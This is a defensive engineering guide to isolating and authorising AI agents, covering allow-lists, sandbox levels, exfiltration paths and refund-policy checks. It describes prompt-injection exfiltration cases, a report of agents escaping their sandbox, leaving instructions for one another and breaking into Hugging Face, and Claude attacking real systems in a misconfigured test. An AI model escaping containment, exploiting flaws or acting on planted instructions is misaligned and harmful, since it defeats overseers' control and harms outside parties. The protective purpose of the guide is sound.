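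Claude Cowork allowed connections to only a short list of domains, which had to include Anthropic's own API because the product can't work without it. The security firm PromptArmor found that instructions hidden in a file could make Claude upload the user's other files through that API to someone else's account. Willison (2026) linked to the findings on 14 January in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*.

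The virtual machine was not breached, and the transfer complied with the rule on destinations because the files went to an approved domain. But nothing checked which account received them. Anthropic had treated the list of approved domains as a filter on destinations, but came to see each entry as allowing every function available through that domain. Allowing its API had also allowed uploads to any Anthropic account.

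Anthropic fixed this by putting a proxy inside the virtual machine to decrypt and inspect traffic to its API. The proxy passes only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token and rejects any other key, even a valid one, so files can go only to the account that the session belongs to. It also blocks request headers that could make Anthropic's servers fetch something from elsewhere, since that would have been another way to send data out.

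Anthropic's servers couldn't make this check because they can't distinguish Cowork's requests from those of any other customer's program. Only a component close to the session can determine which token its requests should carry. But a proxy inside the virtual machine is more exposed than one outside it, because code that took full control of the machine might be able to interfere with the proxy. A company that runs its own sandboxes can put the proxy just outside the sandbox, on its only connection, where the proxy can still identify which session each request came from.

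The shop can apply the same fix to its model provider and email service. Its proxy should discard any credential that arrives with a request and add the shop's own. Hostile code that supplied another account's key could then write only to the shop's account.

The part of Cowork that failed was the proxy Anthropic had written itself, while the established software it used for isolation did not fail. Anthropic advises other developers to be wary of custom components. The shop should use a well-tested proxy, such as Envoy or Squid, and write only the rules itself.

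Broad lists of allowed domains are common because developers don't want to find missing domains through failed builds. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives a preset list of about 70 domains that developers often need, including github.com, google.com and azure.com. The list is convenient for a coding agent working on public code, but it would be a poor choice for an agent that can read customers' orders, because strangers can open accounts on all three of these domains and store data there.

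### Trace the indirect routes

A sandbox with no internet access may still be able to reach a service that has it. Package mirrors, caches and message services can fetch things a client requests, store what one client writes for another to read, or do both. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the company's July 2026 incident, in which a shared package service linked supposedly isolated agents to each other and to the internet.

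The shop can find these routes by drawing a graph, with a point for each program or service. An arrow from A to B means that something in A can cause data to arrive at B.

1. Start with the sandbox and draw an arrow to everything it can contact.
2. For each service it can contact, find out where that service can connect and who can read what it stores. Use its actual network rules and permissions, because its documentation may cover only its intended use.
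3. Add those places to the graph and repeat step 2 for each of them, until there is nothing new to add.
4. Mark every point that strangers can read from or write to.
5. Look for any path from the sandbox to a marked point. Remove an arrow or put a check on it, then trace the paths again.

Suppose the shop later lets customers' scripts install Python packages from an internal mirror, a server that keeps copies of public packages. The sandbox's list now contains one internal address, which looks harmless.

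| Arrow | Why it exists |
|---|---|
| Sandbox → mirror | Scripts can request packages and upload new ones |
| Mirror → internet | The mirror downloads any package that it doesn't have |
| Mirror → website build server | The build server installs packages from the same mirror |
| Build server → internet | The build server publishes the shop's website |

In the graph, the sandbox is two arrows from the internet, by way of the package mirror. The shop can remove the mirror's own internet connection and have a separate job bring in packages that an employee has approved, so that a request from the sandbox can no longer cause a download. When the shop traces the graph again, it finds a longer path. A script could upload a package to the mirror, and the build server could later install it. Making the mirror read-only for the sandbox closes that path.

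Some shared services are easy to overlook. OpenAI caches the cloud environments in which Codex runs, and its *Cloud environments* notes that business customers' caches are shared among everyone with access to the environment. The model provider also needs a point on the graph. If the harness can turn on the provider's web search, one arrow runs from the harness to the provider and another from the provider to the internet. The shop's rule against web tools removes the second arrow.

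The shop should also trace the arrows backward to find how a stranger's text could get in. After the phishing exercise, Anthropic's staff discussed the working prompt in the company's internal chat. Somebody then pointed out that some of Anthropic's agents read that chat, so the staff added a distinctive string to the thread that would help them notice if an agent picked it up. A chat service that seems to be just for people can carry instructions from one agent's work into another's.

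Some connections can't be removed. The support agent has to email customers, so there will always be a path from the order database to the outside world. The shop can still check each reply's recipient and limit which orders the agent can read.

### Agents that need the internet

The support agent needs few connections, but Priya may want the internal assistant to compare suppliers' prices online, and a coding agent may need to download a dozen packages before it can run a test. If the restrictions block this work, employees will look for ways around them.

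Packages are easier to handle, because a program can often install them before the agent starts. Codex's cloud service runs a set-up phase with internet access, removes any secrets the set-up needed, and then starts the agent, offline by default. This works if the developers know in advance what the job requires. If they don't, an internal mirror of approved packages is usually better than giving the agent access to public package sites, although somebody has to keep the mirror up to date.

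An agent can do web research using cached content instead of live pages. OpenAI's Codex, for example, normally searches an index that OpenAI maintains. Its searches therefore don't send requests to a website that an attacker chose, and it is less exposed to newly planted malicious pages. OpenAI still tells users to treat the results as untrusted. Cached content may also be out of date, which matters when a task needs current prices.

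Read-only access lets the agent load live pages. The proxy permits GET and a couple of similar methods, and blocks those that submit or delete data. For encrypted websites, it has to decrypt the traffic to see the method. *Codex CLI Network Proxy* explains that Codex's read-only mode turns off SOCKS5, a general-purpose way of relaying connections, because the proxy can't inspect their contents.

Read-only access is good at preventing unwanted changes, but it doesn't prevent leaks. A 100-character token fits easily in a web address, so a single GET request to an attacker's website is enough to send it.

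Case-by-case exceptions are the most flexible choice. OpenAI (2026) uses them for its staff's coding agents. Its policy allows expected destinations, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar domains. Staff can't override these rules, and web searches can return only cached results.

The main danger is that exceptions accumulate. If a developer approves a domain in Claude Code and chooses not to be asked again, the domain stays open in later sessions. A rule that lets the built-in web tool fetch pages from a domain also opens that domain to shell commands, which can send data there. Claude Code's automatic mode has a stricter option. The model lists the hosts a command needs, a separate classifier reviews the command and the hosts together, and any approval lasts only while that command runs. This is a better design for temporary access, although the classifier can make mistakes.

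Someone also has to decide on exceptions. The support agent works at night, when nobody is available to ask, so its proxy should refuse unlisted destinations and log them for Priya to read in the morning. The shop shouldn't assume that refusal is the default. In the mode that skips permission prompts, Claude Code allows unlisted hosts unless someone has set the list to be strict.

None of these options makes it safe to combine open browsing with private records because, as Anthropic warns, any arrangement that allows outgoing connections can leak data the agent can read. For Priya's price research, the shop can run a separate agent with access to the live web but not to orders, staff records or the internal network. She can give it a list of products and read its report herself. If an attacker takes over that agent through a web page, the agent can send out only the product list and whatever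 else Priya typed.

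## Choose and configure a sandbox

Without network access, a customer's script can't send data to an outside website, but it can still read or delete files on its machine, use up memory and interfere with other programs. A sandbox limits this damage. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the machine's software the untrusted code can reach directly.

The most important part of that software is the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory, files, devices and network connections. A program can do arithmetic by itself, but to open a file or start another program it has to make a system call, which is a request to the kernel. Linux has several hundred system calls, and the code that handles them has full control of the machine. A flaw in that code can therefore let a program bypass every restriction the kernel enforces.

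### Four levels of isolation

The lightest kind of sandbox runs the program as an ordinary process but has the kernel refuse some of its requests. macOS does this with Seatbelt. On Linux, Bubblewrap shows a program only chosen folders, Landlock limits the files and ports it can use, and seccomp blocks system calls by type. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) combines Landlock and seccomp. The kernel enforces the fixed rules. When a decision depends on the details of a request, such as the address a program wants to connect to, a supervising process outside the sandbox allows the request, refuses it or carries it out on the program's behalf.

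A container is a process on the host machine's kernel, but it gets its own file system, process list and network. Docker, the most common container software, blocks about 44 system calls by default. Unlike virtual machines, all the containers on a machine share one kernel, so a kernel bug that one container can exploit threatens the rest, as *Tracekit Box* (2026) points out.

gVisor, which Google developed, puts a second kernel between the container and the real one. This second kernel, the Sentry, runs as an ordinary program and answers the container's system calls itself. According to gVisor's introduction to its security, the Sentry makes only a limited set of calls to the host's kernel. Its developers wrote it in Go, a language that prevents many of the memory errors that plague kernels.

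A virtual machine has its own kernel, and the processor helps keep it separate from the host. Code that takes over that kernel still controls only that virtual machine. The hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, gives each one virtual devices such as a disk and a network card. Firecracker, which Amazon built for its cloud, provides only a few devices, far fewer than desktop hypervisors do, which leaves less code to attack. Virtual machines stripped down in this way are called microVMs.

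| Level | What code inside can still touch | What must fail for it to get out | What may not work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process restrictions | Permitted files, and the host's kernel through permitted system calls | The host's kernel | Tools that need temporary folders nobody has listed |
| Container | Its own files and the host's kernel | The host's kernel | Programs that need administrator rights |
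| gVisor | Its own files and the Sentry | The Sentry, and then usually the host's kernel | Programs that rely on details of Linux that gVisor handles differently |
| Virtual machine | Its own files, its own kernel and the imitation devices | The hypervisor or its device code | Anything on a host that doesn't support virtual machines |

Each step down the table usually makes escape harder. Anthropic rates both gVisor and virtual machines as excellent when set up correctly, but warns that a virtual machine's isolation depends on the quality of its hypervisor and device code. *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026) also describes language-level isolation, in which a runtime such as WebAssembly confines the code. This suits short calculations, but ordinary Python packages may need changes to run in it.

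At every level, "its own files" includes any folder shared with the sandbox. If the shop shared its whole disk, a script could read everything on it without escaping the sandbox.

### What isolation costs in time

Virtual machines used to start slowly, but microVMs start about as quickly as containers. Anthropic says Firecracker microVMs start in under 125 milliseconds and use less than 5 MiB of extra memory. Wang and Zheng measured about 6 milliseconds to run a trivial command in their own tool, and Docker took about 44 times as long. They also list about 30 milliseconds for bubblewrap and 200 for gVisor, but didn't benchmark either.

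A full cloud virtual machine takes much longer to start. *The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut and colleagues, 2026) compared containers, hosted sandboxes and cloud virtual machines, and found that start-up times differed by a factor of up to 110, with the hosted sandbox fastest and the cloud virtual machine slowest. Graviet, Pešut and their colleagues all work for Daytona, which sells hosted sandboxes, so the ranking deserves some caution. On a more realistic job, which involved downloading a code project, patching it and running its tests, the slowest option took only about 1.9 times as long as the fastest.

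Loading the software often takes longer than starting the sandbox. In *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026), a container that needed three large Python packages and wasn't yet on the machine took 17.4 seconds to get ready, including 15.0 seconds to download and unpack the packages. Importing one package took 1.0–2.8 seconds even with everything already on disk, while restoring a saved copy of the memory with the package already loaded took 0.29–0.42 seconds. A team that finds its sandboxes slow should therefore prepare the packages in advance before it considers weaker isolation. This could save coding agents a lot of time, since *AgentCgroup* (2026) found that starting the container and the agent took 31–48% of the total task time.

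gVisor also slows some programs after they start. Anthropic reports almost no slowdown for pure calculation, simple system calls that take about twice as long, and a slowdown of 10 to 200 times for programs that constantly open and close files. A large software build might suffer badly. Network delays are much smaller. In the healthcare system that *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes, gVisor added 2–5 milliseconds to each new connection, while the model took 500–3,000 milliseconds to respond.

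Compatibility is harder to predict, and the only reliable check is to run the real job in the sandbox. A program that works in an ordinary container may fail under gVisor because a system file is missing, the file system behaves slightly differently, or slower system calls expose a timing bug.

### Anthropic's three designs

Anthropic uses a different level of isolation in each of its three main agent products.

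| Product | Where code runs | Isolation | Files within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| claude.ai | Anthropic's servers | gVisor container | Temporary files for one session |
| Claude Code | The developer's computer | Seatbelt or bubblewrap | Most files for reading, the project folder for writing |
| Claude Cowork | The office worker's computer | Virtual machine | Folders that the user has shared |

With claude.ai, users never have to judge whether a command is safe, because the code Claude runs can't reach their computers. Anthropic is mainly concerned with protecting its own servers and keeping customers' sessions separate. The disadvantage is that Claude can't work directly on the user's files.

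A coding agent is much less useful without those files, so Claude Code originally ran on the developer's computer with very little isolation. It could read anything, but had to ask before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic thought this was reasonable because developers can usually read a command and tell whether it's dangerous. But developers soon became less attentive to the prompts, so Anthropic added the sandbox, which reduced permission prompts by 84%. It lets the agent write within the project folder without asking and blocks the network by default.

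That figure measures interruptions, not how many harmful actions the sandbox prevented. It means a developer who used to see 100 prompts now sees 16 and has a better chance of reading them. The sandbox also limits the commands that run without a prompt. But a process on the developer's computer, outside the sandbox, can still run a command without restrictions, and a tired developer might approve one. Since the agent can read most files by default, a developer should also block its access to folders that hold keys.

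Claude Cowork does similar work for people who mostly aren't programmers. Anthropic gives the example of this command:

```bash
find . -name "*.tmp" -exec rm {} \;
```

If an agent proposes a command that deletes every `.tmp` file in the current folder and its subfolders, a developer can check it in a few seconds, but asking an accountant to approve it achieves nothing. Anthropic therefore put Cowork in a virtual machine whose limits don't depend on the user's judgement. Choosing isolation based on how well the user can supervise the agent is better than asking how dangerous the agent is in general, because whether a command is safe can depend on who is supervising.

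The first version of Cowork ran the entire agent in a virtual machine, so nothing outside could grant the agent an exception. But if the virtual machine failed to start, Claude couldn't explain the problem. Anthropic moved the agent loop outside and left code execution inside. It also moved local MCP servers outside, partly because some need to work with other programs on the computer. The virtual machine doesn't confine these servers, so a company should vet them like any other software it installs. Isolation can also hide the agent's activity from a company's security software.

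A sandbox has to be easy to use, or people will do without one. In Prasakis's survey, fewer than 40% of the 68 people who used coding agents ran them in a sandbox. He recruited respondents through his own contacts and university forums, and treats the result as an informal signal. Respondents' complaints included difficult set-up and awkward file sharing.

### Whether a sandbox is enough for a highly capable agent

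Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, took up this dispute in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, September 2026), after OpenAI's agents had escaped from their test environment and broken into Hugging Face. He presents himself mostly as a referee of other people's arguments. He says the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in the package service that was their only permitted way out, but he also lists ordinary mistakes by OpenAI. One of its teams saw an agent post to an unauthorised message board in late May and did nothing. In July, staff rebuilt the affected server without fixing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

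Those facts could mean that the agents had become too capable for sandboxes, or that OpenAI had a poor sandbox and didn't monitor it. Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher whom Willison (2026) quotes, takes the second view. He thinks that a freely available model from 2025 could have managed a similar escape with the right tools, and that the incident surprises only people who assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were more secure.

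Anthropic's experience partly supports him. Its own proxy failed in the Cowork leak, but the hypervisor, gVisor and seccomp have held across its products. After OpenAI's incident, Anthropic also reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found three cases in which Claude had attacked real systems. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with a partner had left the environment open to the internet, so Claude didn't have to defeat any isolation software.

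Anthropic's May 2026 account of its products is good evidence for using established software and checking the configuration, but weaker evidence that it will hold against the most capable agents. Software that has withstood years of human attacks may not resist a model that finds new flaws quickly. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) quotes a researcher's conclusion that an off-the-shelf virtual machine can't contain a modern agent with strong hacking skills.

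Some of the pessimists want stronger sandboxes. *Airlock* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing isolation isn't sufficient, because agents have already escaped from both containers and virtual machines. A supervisor program enforces the file and network rules and holds the credentials. If it runs on the same host as the agent, an agent that takes over the host can change the rules and the logs. Airlock puts the agent and the supervisor in separate virtual machines, which the processor protects from each other and from the host. The agent's virtual machine has no usable disk or network connection of its own, so it has to send every file and network request to the supervisor's virtual machine.

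Under this design, the rules still apply after the agent has taken over its own virtual machine, even if the host is also hostile. The slowdown is moderate for most agent work. File operations and short messages slowed by less than 15%, but network throughput fell by 51–70%. Airlock is a prototype on an Arm development board, and versions for AMD and Intel processors would need the manufacturers' help. Its protection also depends on the hardware, the firmware and the supervisor having no exploitable flaws.

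Another objection is that an agent can do harm through connections that its sandbox allows, however strong the isolation is. Green, quoted by Willison, points out that the instructions OpenAI's agents left for each other in the shared package cache changed what the recipients did. He thinks email, chat and shared documents could carry instructions between people's personal agents in the same way. Abdollahi and colleagues accept this objection and don't claim that Airlock can judge the intent behind a permitted action.

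Established isolation software is safer than anything a small team could write, but it still has flaws that a capable enough attacker will find. For most companies, the practical response is to use it, install security updates quickly, remove features the task doesn't need, and keep anything valuable off the machine in case the isolation fails. A laboratory that tests a model's hacking skills needs much more protection.

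### A sandbox for the spreadsheet scripts

The support agent is most like claude.ai. It runs on a server and works on files from strangers, with nobody watching who could judge its commands.

The shop should run each script in a gVisor container on a separate cloud machine. Process restrictions and ordinary containers are less suitable because they expose the host's kernel to code that a stranger may have influenced. Wang and Zheng, who make a process sandbox, recommend a microVM when hostile code from different customers runs on the same machine. The person who prepared the spreadsheet could have used a model with unusual hacking skill, even if the model that writes the script has none.

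Firecracker would also be a good choice, but gVisor is easier for the shop because it works with ordinary container images and doesn't need a host that can run virtual machines. Many cloud machines are themselves virtual machines and can't run others inside them. Willison ran into this limit when he asked Claude to test a microVM sandbox in Anthropic's cloud coding environment, which is itself a Firecracker virtual machine. gVisor's worst slowdowns matter little here, since the scripts open one spreadsheet and spend most of their time calculating. Even if all 200 daily tickets needed three scripts, and each script took three seconds to start, the total startup time would be 30 minutes a day.

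On the separate machine, a small program called the runner accepts a script and a spreadsheet from the harness, starts the container and returns the result. The shop has to add this connection to its firewall's list, and the machine shouldn't be able to open connections of its own. It should hold no payment token, no copy of the order database and no cloud permissions. An attacker who got through both gVisor and the host's kernel would find only the spreadsheet being processed. The shop can rebuild the machine from a clean copy every night so that the attacker can't stay on it and wait for more data.

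In this arrangement, which Willison calls the external sandbox pattern, the agent runs outside the sandbox and its code runs inside. In November 2026 he released three sandbox servers that let coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex work this way.

### Configure the sandbox

1. Prepare an image with Python and the spreadsheet packages. Nothing then needs downloading while a customer's file is present.
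2. Share only the script and the spreadsheet, read-only. Make the rest of the container's file system read-only too, apart from a small temporary folder in memory.
3. Keep secrets and startup configuration out. This includes keys, login files, and any settings that a program loads automatically when it starts.
4. Run the script as an ordinary user, remove the special privileges that Linux can grant to programs, and prevent the script from gaining new ones.
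5. Limit memory, processor use and the number of processes. Have the runner stop the container after 60 seconds, because a script might interfere with a timer inside the sandbox.
6. Destroy the container and delete the ticket's files when the script ends, including after an error.

For ticket 4821, the runner might use this command, adapted from Anthropic's example:

```bash
docker run --rm --name ticket-4821 \
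  --runtime=runsc \
  --network none \
  --read-only \
  --tmpfs /tmp:rw,noexec,nosuid,size=100m \
  --user 1000:1000 \
  --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges \
  --memory 1g --cpus 1 --pids-limit 100 \
  -v /jobs/4821:/job:ro \
  spreadsheet-tools python /job/total.py
```

The `runsc` setting selects gVisor, and the line beginning with `-v` shares the ticket's folder read-only. The command doesn't include the 60-second limit, so the runner has to enforce it by stopping the container directly, because ending the command that started the container doesn't always stop it.

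The shop should test the limits by running harmless scripts that try to break them and checking that each one fails. One script can write to the ticket's folder, another can request 2 GB of memory, and a third can run for two minutes.

Step 3 also matters for coding agents. Anthropic received three reports of flaws in which Claude Code acted on material from a downloaded project before the user had agreed to trust the folder. In the simplest case, the project's settings could make Claude Code run a command at startup. Anthropic fixed all three flaws by making Claude Code wait for the user's consent before reading or running such material. The sandbox couldn't help if the program responsible for setting it up had already followed the project's instructions.

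Reusing a container can save a few seconds. Readie, for example, can keep one running so that later scripts in the same session can use the same packages and variables. The shop could do this within a single ticket, but if it reused a container for the next customer, a hostile script could leave something behind that reads or alters that customer's spreadsheet.

Some agents have to change files. Cowork lets users share a folder as read-only, as read-write, or as read-write without permission to delete. The third mode is useful for an agent that sorts documents, although the agent may still be able to overwrite files it can't delete. Another option is an overlay, which stores the agent's changes separately so that a person can inspect them before applying them.

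Shared folders can also contain symbolic links, which are entries that point to files elsewhere. A program that checks only the link's location might approve a link in a permitted folder that points to a private file outside it. The program should follow the link to the real file, then check whether that file is in a permitted folder.

### Take care with what comes out

A file that is harmless inside a sandbox may be dangerous outside it. Suppose a coding agent may write only in its project folder, and it changes the project's build script. Even though the sandbox has worked as intended, the changed script will run with all of a developer's permissions if the developer later builds the project outside the sandbox. Miner (2026), in *The Agent Stayed in the Sandbox. The Command Still Ran*, describes research by the firm Pillar Security that found this kind of weakness, in which a trusted program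 later ran a file the agent had written.

Many programs read files automatically, so it is hard to avoid running anything the agent wrote. Code editors load project settings, build servers pick up new scripts, and spreadsheet programs can run macros. A team should list the programs that read the agent's output folder and find out what each does with the files. The team can make the settings and build files read-only for the agent, review any changes to them, and run the project's tests in another sandbox.

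The shop can avoid most of this because its scripts don't need to produce files. Each one prints its result as text, which the runner passes to the harness. If the task is to total a column, the runner should accept only a single number. For tasks that need a longer answer, the runner can limit the length, but the text may still contain a stranger's instructions, which the model will read.

If the shop later lets the agent send corrected spreadsheets back to customers, the runner should build each new file itself from plain values, without macros, formulas or links. Priya shouldn't open the script's version on her own computer, where she is logged in to the refund page.

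Notes an agent keeps for itself need the same care. Anthropic warns that hostile instructions in a saved memory or a long-lived work folder can take effect again each time the agent starts, long after the sandbox that first held the file is deleted. The support agent should start each ticket without notes from earlier ones and get any order history it needs from the shop's database.

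## Authorise each tool call

Suppose a customer opens ticket 4830 and quotes order 76802, which belongs to another customer. The harness takes the order number from the ticket, as it should, and gets a token for that order. The support agent then proposes a $45 refund. The agent's identity is genuine, its token is valid, the connection is on the firewall's list and the sandbox is intact. The refund is still wrong, because none of those controls compares the customer on the ticket with the customer on the order.

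Such mistakes are also hard to find afterwards. Anthropic warns that when hostile text in a tool's result leads an agent to send data out, the call appears in the log as successful and authorised. The shop therefore has to check each call against its own records before the call runs.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on their behalf. Phones had this problem before agents did. An app without permission to read the phone's location could get it through the settings app, which had permission. The shop's customers can't send requests to its payment provider, but they can write to an agent whose requests lead to payments.

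*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) treats prompt injection as a version of the same problem. It argues that the check must establish whether the right person authorised this action for this task, as well as whether the agent holds a valid credential. The customer on ticket 4830 isn't entitled to a refund on order 76802, so the agent has no authority to issue them one.

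Agents can also misuse each other's authority. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this in a system where each agent's messages went to all the others. A third-party search agent had no access to the front door, but the smart-lock agent unlocked it when the search agent asked. The lock agent had the necessary permission, and no control checked where the request had started. A trustworthy search agent could make the same request after reading a hostile web page.

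### Where to limit a call

| What to limit | In the shop |
|---|---|
| Tools the agent can see | No tool for deleting orders or changing prices |
| Tools it can use at this step | No refund until an order lookup has succeeded, and none after the ticket closes |
| Arguments | The ticket's own order, and no more than $50 |
| Data returned | Items, prices and delivery status, but no card details |
| What a sub-agent inherits | The spreadsheet-reader gets one file and no access to refunds |

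Hiding a tool, for example with a feature flag, is the simplest limit. But a refund tool that stays available can send $5 to the right customer or $500 to the wrong one. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) compares its own system, which checks arguments, with a filter that removes whole tools before the task starts. The filter blocked more useful work and let more attacks through, because it could only remove a tool or allow every use of it.

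Many developers may limit which tools a model can see without realising that the values in its calls go unchecked. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites an audit of three agent frameworks. All three controlled which tools the model could see, but none checked the values in a call by default.

Ordinary code can enforce the limit on steps without a model's judgement. The harness tracks whether the lookup has succeeded and whether the ticket is open, so it can refuse a refund at the wrong stage.

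If the order lookup doesn't return card numbers, it can't leak them. Returning less data also exposes the agent to fewer fields that customers can write in, such as delivery notes, where a stranger could leave instructions for it.

A program can check that a sub-agent's permissions are a subset of its parent's, but judging whether the task is legitimate is harder. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic reviewer that checks the task when the main agent hands it over. It checks then because, inside the sub-agent, the main agent's instruction takes the place of the user's message, so everything in that instruction looks authorised. The reviewer also examines the sub-agent's actions when its results come back, and attaches a warning if it finds a problem.

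*Bounded Agents* (2026) tested delegation limits by inserting the attacker's call directly, as if the model had obeyed the attacker. This assumption is realistic, since all 13 frontier models in a Gray Swan test it cites followed planted instructions at least some of the time. Eighteen attacks still succeeded across four sets of tasks. In four of these attacks, the policy's list of dangerous combinations was missing a pair, so enforcing the policy perfectly wouldn't have stopped them.

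### The refund policy

The refund service holds the payment token, so it should also run the policy. In readable pseudocode:

```text
when the support agent requests a refund of AMOUNT on TICKET:
    ORDER = the order recorded on TICKET

    refuse if any fact needed below is missing
    refuse if TICKET is closed
    refuse if ORDER.customer is not TICKET.customer
    refuse if AMOUNT is zero or less, or more than $50
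    refuse if AMOUNT is more than ORDER.paid - ORDER.refunded
    refuse if the agent has already refunded ORDER
    refuse if refunds_today + AMOUNT is more than $1,000

    otherwise record the refund and pay it
```

Here are the broken lamp on ticket 4821 and the wrong order on ticket 4830:

| Check | Ticket 4821, $30 | Ticket 4830, $45 |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket is open | Yes | Yes |
| Order belongs to the ticket's customer | Yes | **No** |
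| Amount is within $50 | Yes | Yes |
| Amount is within the balance | Yes, $60 paid | Yes, $80 paid |
| First refund by the agent on this order | Yes | Yes |
| Daily total stays within $1,000 | Yes, $410 + $30 = $440 | Yes, $440 + $45 = $485 |
| Result | Allowed | Refused |

The service would stop at the first failure, but the remaining rows show that the second refund fails only the ownership check. Without the rule against refunding an order twice, the agent could refund a $120 order in three calls of $40, each within the limit.

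The ownership check is only as reliable as the shop's record of who wrote the ticket. Anyone can type another customer's name or fake an email address, so the shop should identify the customer from a login, or from a link it sends to the email address on the order.

According to Surapani and colleagues, one of the main unsolved problems in agent authorisation is how to limit the combined effect of calls that are each permitted. The shop can keep a running total of money, but information is much harder to limit because there is no obvious way to add up what an agent has revealed in 50 individually harmless answers.

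When the service refuses a call, a specific reason helps the agent correct a mistake, such as asking for $55. But *guardscope* (2026) describes an attack that extracts information from refusals. If the agent told the customer that order 76802 belonged to someone else, the customer would learn that the order exists. To prevent this, the service can log the exact reason and tell the agent only that this ticket doesn't qualify for a refund.

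None of these rules can establish whether the lamp was broken, so a customer who lies about their own order can still get up to $50.

### Three designs for less predictable tasks

A fixed policy suits the support agent because its job is narrow. *NOMOS* (2026) tries to make such policies easier to produce by compiling written rules into tool-call checks that a program can verify in advance. But Priya can ask the internal assistant for almost anything, so nobody can write a separate policy for every request.

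*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) attaches permissions to resources instead of tools. For example, a user can grant permission to read the calendar for June 2026, and the same permission applies whether the agent uses an API or a browser. Each application supplies code that works out which permissions a call needs, and AC4A refuses the call unless the user has granted all of them. On a web page, it hides the parts that the agent is not allowed to see.

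This suits people who think in terms of "my June calendar" rather than tool names. But somebody has to write and maintain a map of each application, and any unmapped part of a web page stays visible. AC4A also can't yet directly express a condition such as "checkout under $200", so enforcing the refund limit with it would be awkward.

Progent, Shi and colleagues' system, has a model draft the policy and a program check it:

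1. Before the agent reads any outside data, a model drafts rules from the user's request. A rule might allow messages to one named colleague.
2. Ordinary code checks every tool call against the rules and refuses any call that no rule allows.
3. When a tool returns new information, the model may propose different rules.
4. A solver, which is a program that settles logical questions, compares the new rules with the old. Changes that only remove permissions take effect immediately, and any change that adds one needs approval.

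If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, an automatic change from *P* to *P*′ must satisfy:

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

If a hostile email causes the model to add permission to forward the inbox, the solver detects the addition. But the solver only checks whether permissions have grown, so it misses any that were too broad from the start. If the first draft allowed messages to anyone, the model could narrow the rule to one recipient chosen by an attacker, and the solver would accept the change.

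Ji and colleagues' SEAgent uses labels that record where data came from. It also labels each tool by what it acts on, how sensitive the action is, and whether its output is private or untrusted. It keeps a graph of how information moves between users, agents and tools. A typical rule blocks a sensitive action if untrusted outside data has reached the agent requesting it. In the smart-lock case, SEAgent traced the request back to the unverified search agent and refused to unlock the door.

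Labels that coarse would stop the shop's support agent from working. Every refund starts with a ticket from a stranger, so a rule that blocks sensitive actions after untrusted input would block every refund. *AutoDojo* (2026) describes two more precise systems, CaMeL and ROPE, that track where each argument came from. ROPE blocks a call if a sensitive value came from untrusted content instead of from the user.

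Even this isn't enough when the task depends on untrusted content. In a scenario from Ji and colleagues, a homeowner asks CaMeL to let in a guest whose ID is in a recent message. An attacker has altered the message, so CaMeL gives access to the wrong person. CaMeL needed an independent record of the guest's ID, just as the refund service needs its own record of who placed the order.

### What the tests found

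AgentDojo is a set of simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the data that tools return.

| | Progent | AC4A | SEAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call that matches no rule | Refused | Refused | Allowed |
| Main tests | AgentDojo and ASB, another set of attacks | Two worked demonstrations | AgentDojo and InjecAgent, another set of attacks |
| Attack success without it and with it | 39.9% and 1.0% on AgentDojo; 70.3% and 3.9% on ASB | Not measured | 39.1% and 0% on AgentDojo; 0% with it on InjecAgent |
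| Effect on useful work | Little change | Not measured | Correct tool calls fell from 73.0% to 68.3% on API-Bank, with its memory component on |

Shi and colleagues used gpt-4o both to run the agent and to write the rules. They approved every added permission automatically, to imitate a careless user, so Progent can do better than 1.0%. When a person reviewed the rules, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6% of the rule changes needed approval, few enough for a person to read properly.

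gpt-4o is an old model, and newer ones resist more attacks without help. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, attack success was 6.8% before Progent and 0.5% after. The relative improvement is similar, but a company with a current model has fewer successful attacks left to prevent.

SEAgent can reduce useful work even when it wrongly flags few tasks. In a version of API-Bank, a set of ordinary tool-use tasks, it wrongly flagged none of the tasks that needed one or two tools and 5.1% of those that needed more. Ji and colleagues regard the average loss of useful work with the memory component as modest, but correct calls on two-tool tasks fell from 74.4% to 50.0%. They also switched the rules off when they tested tasks involving several agents. Their evidence on confused deputies is a case study because they found no large test set.

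Sharma and Grossman's demonstrations show AC4A working as designed. In a flight-booking task with GPT-5.4-mini, it blocked the agent from seeing July's calendar when the user had granted access only to June. It also hid the payment card until the user granted access. Sharma and Grossman triggered the forbidden requests deliberately, so the demonstrations don't show how AC4A affects normal work.

Later work hasn't overturned Progent's result, but it hasn't tested it very hard. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) repeated the test on a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, with an attack aimed at the model that writes the rules. *guardscope* reports that the defence held, but that the study used a single attack template. In Shi and colleagues' own tests of this kind, roughly 0.5–4.2% of attacks succeeded. *AutoDojo* adds that measured success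 rates are only a lower bound if the attacker prepared against a different rule-writing model from the one in use.

Some evidence suggests that fixed rules resist attacks better. *Only What You've Signed up For* (2026) tests a method that enforces a policy as the model writes a tool call, so the model can't produce a forbidden one. When the policy was fixed in advance, no attack succeeded, even when the attacker adapted. When a model chose the policy, attackers breached it in around 10% of the banking scenarios and in none of the scenarios in the other three sets.

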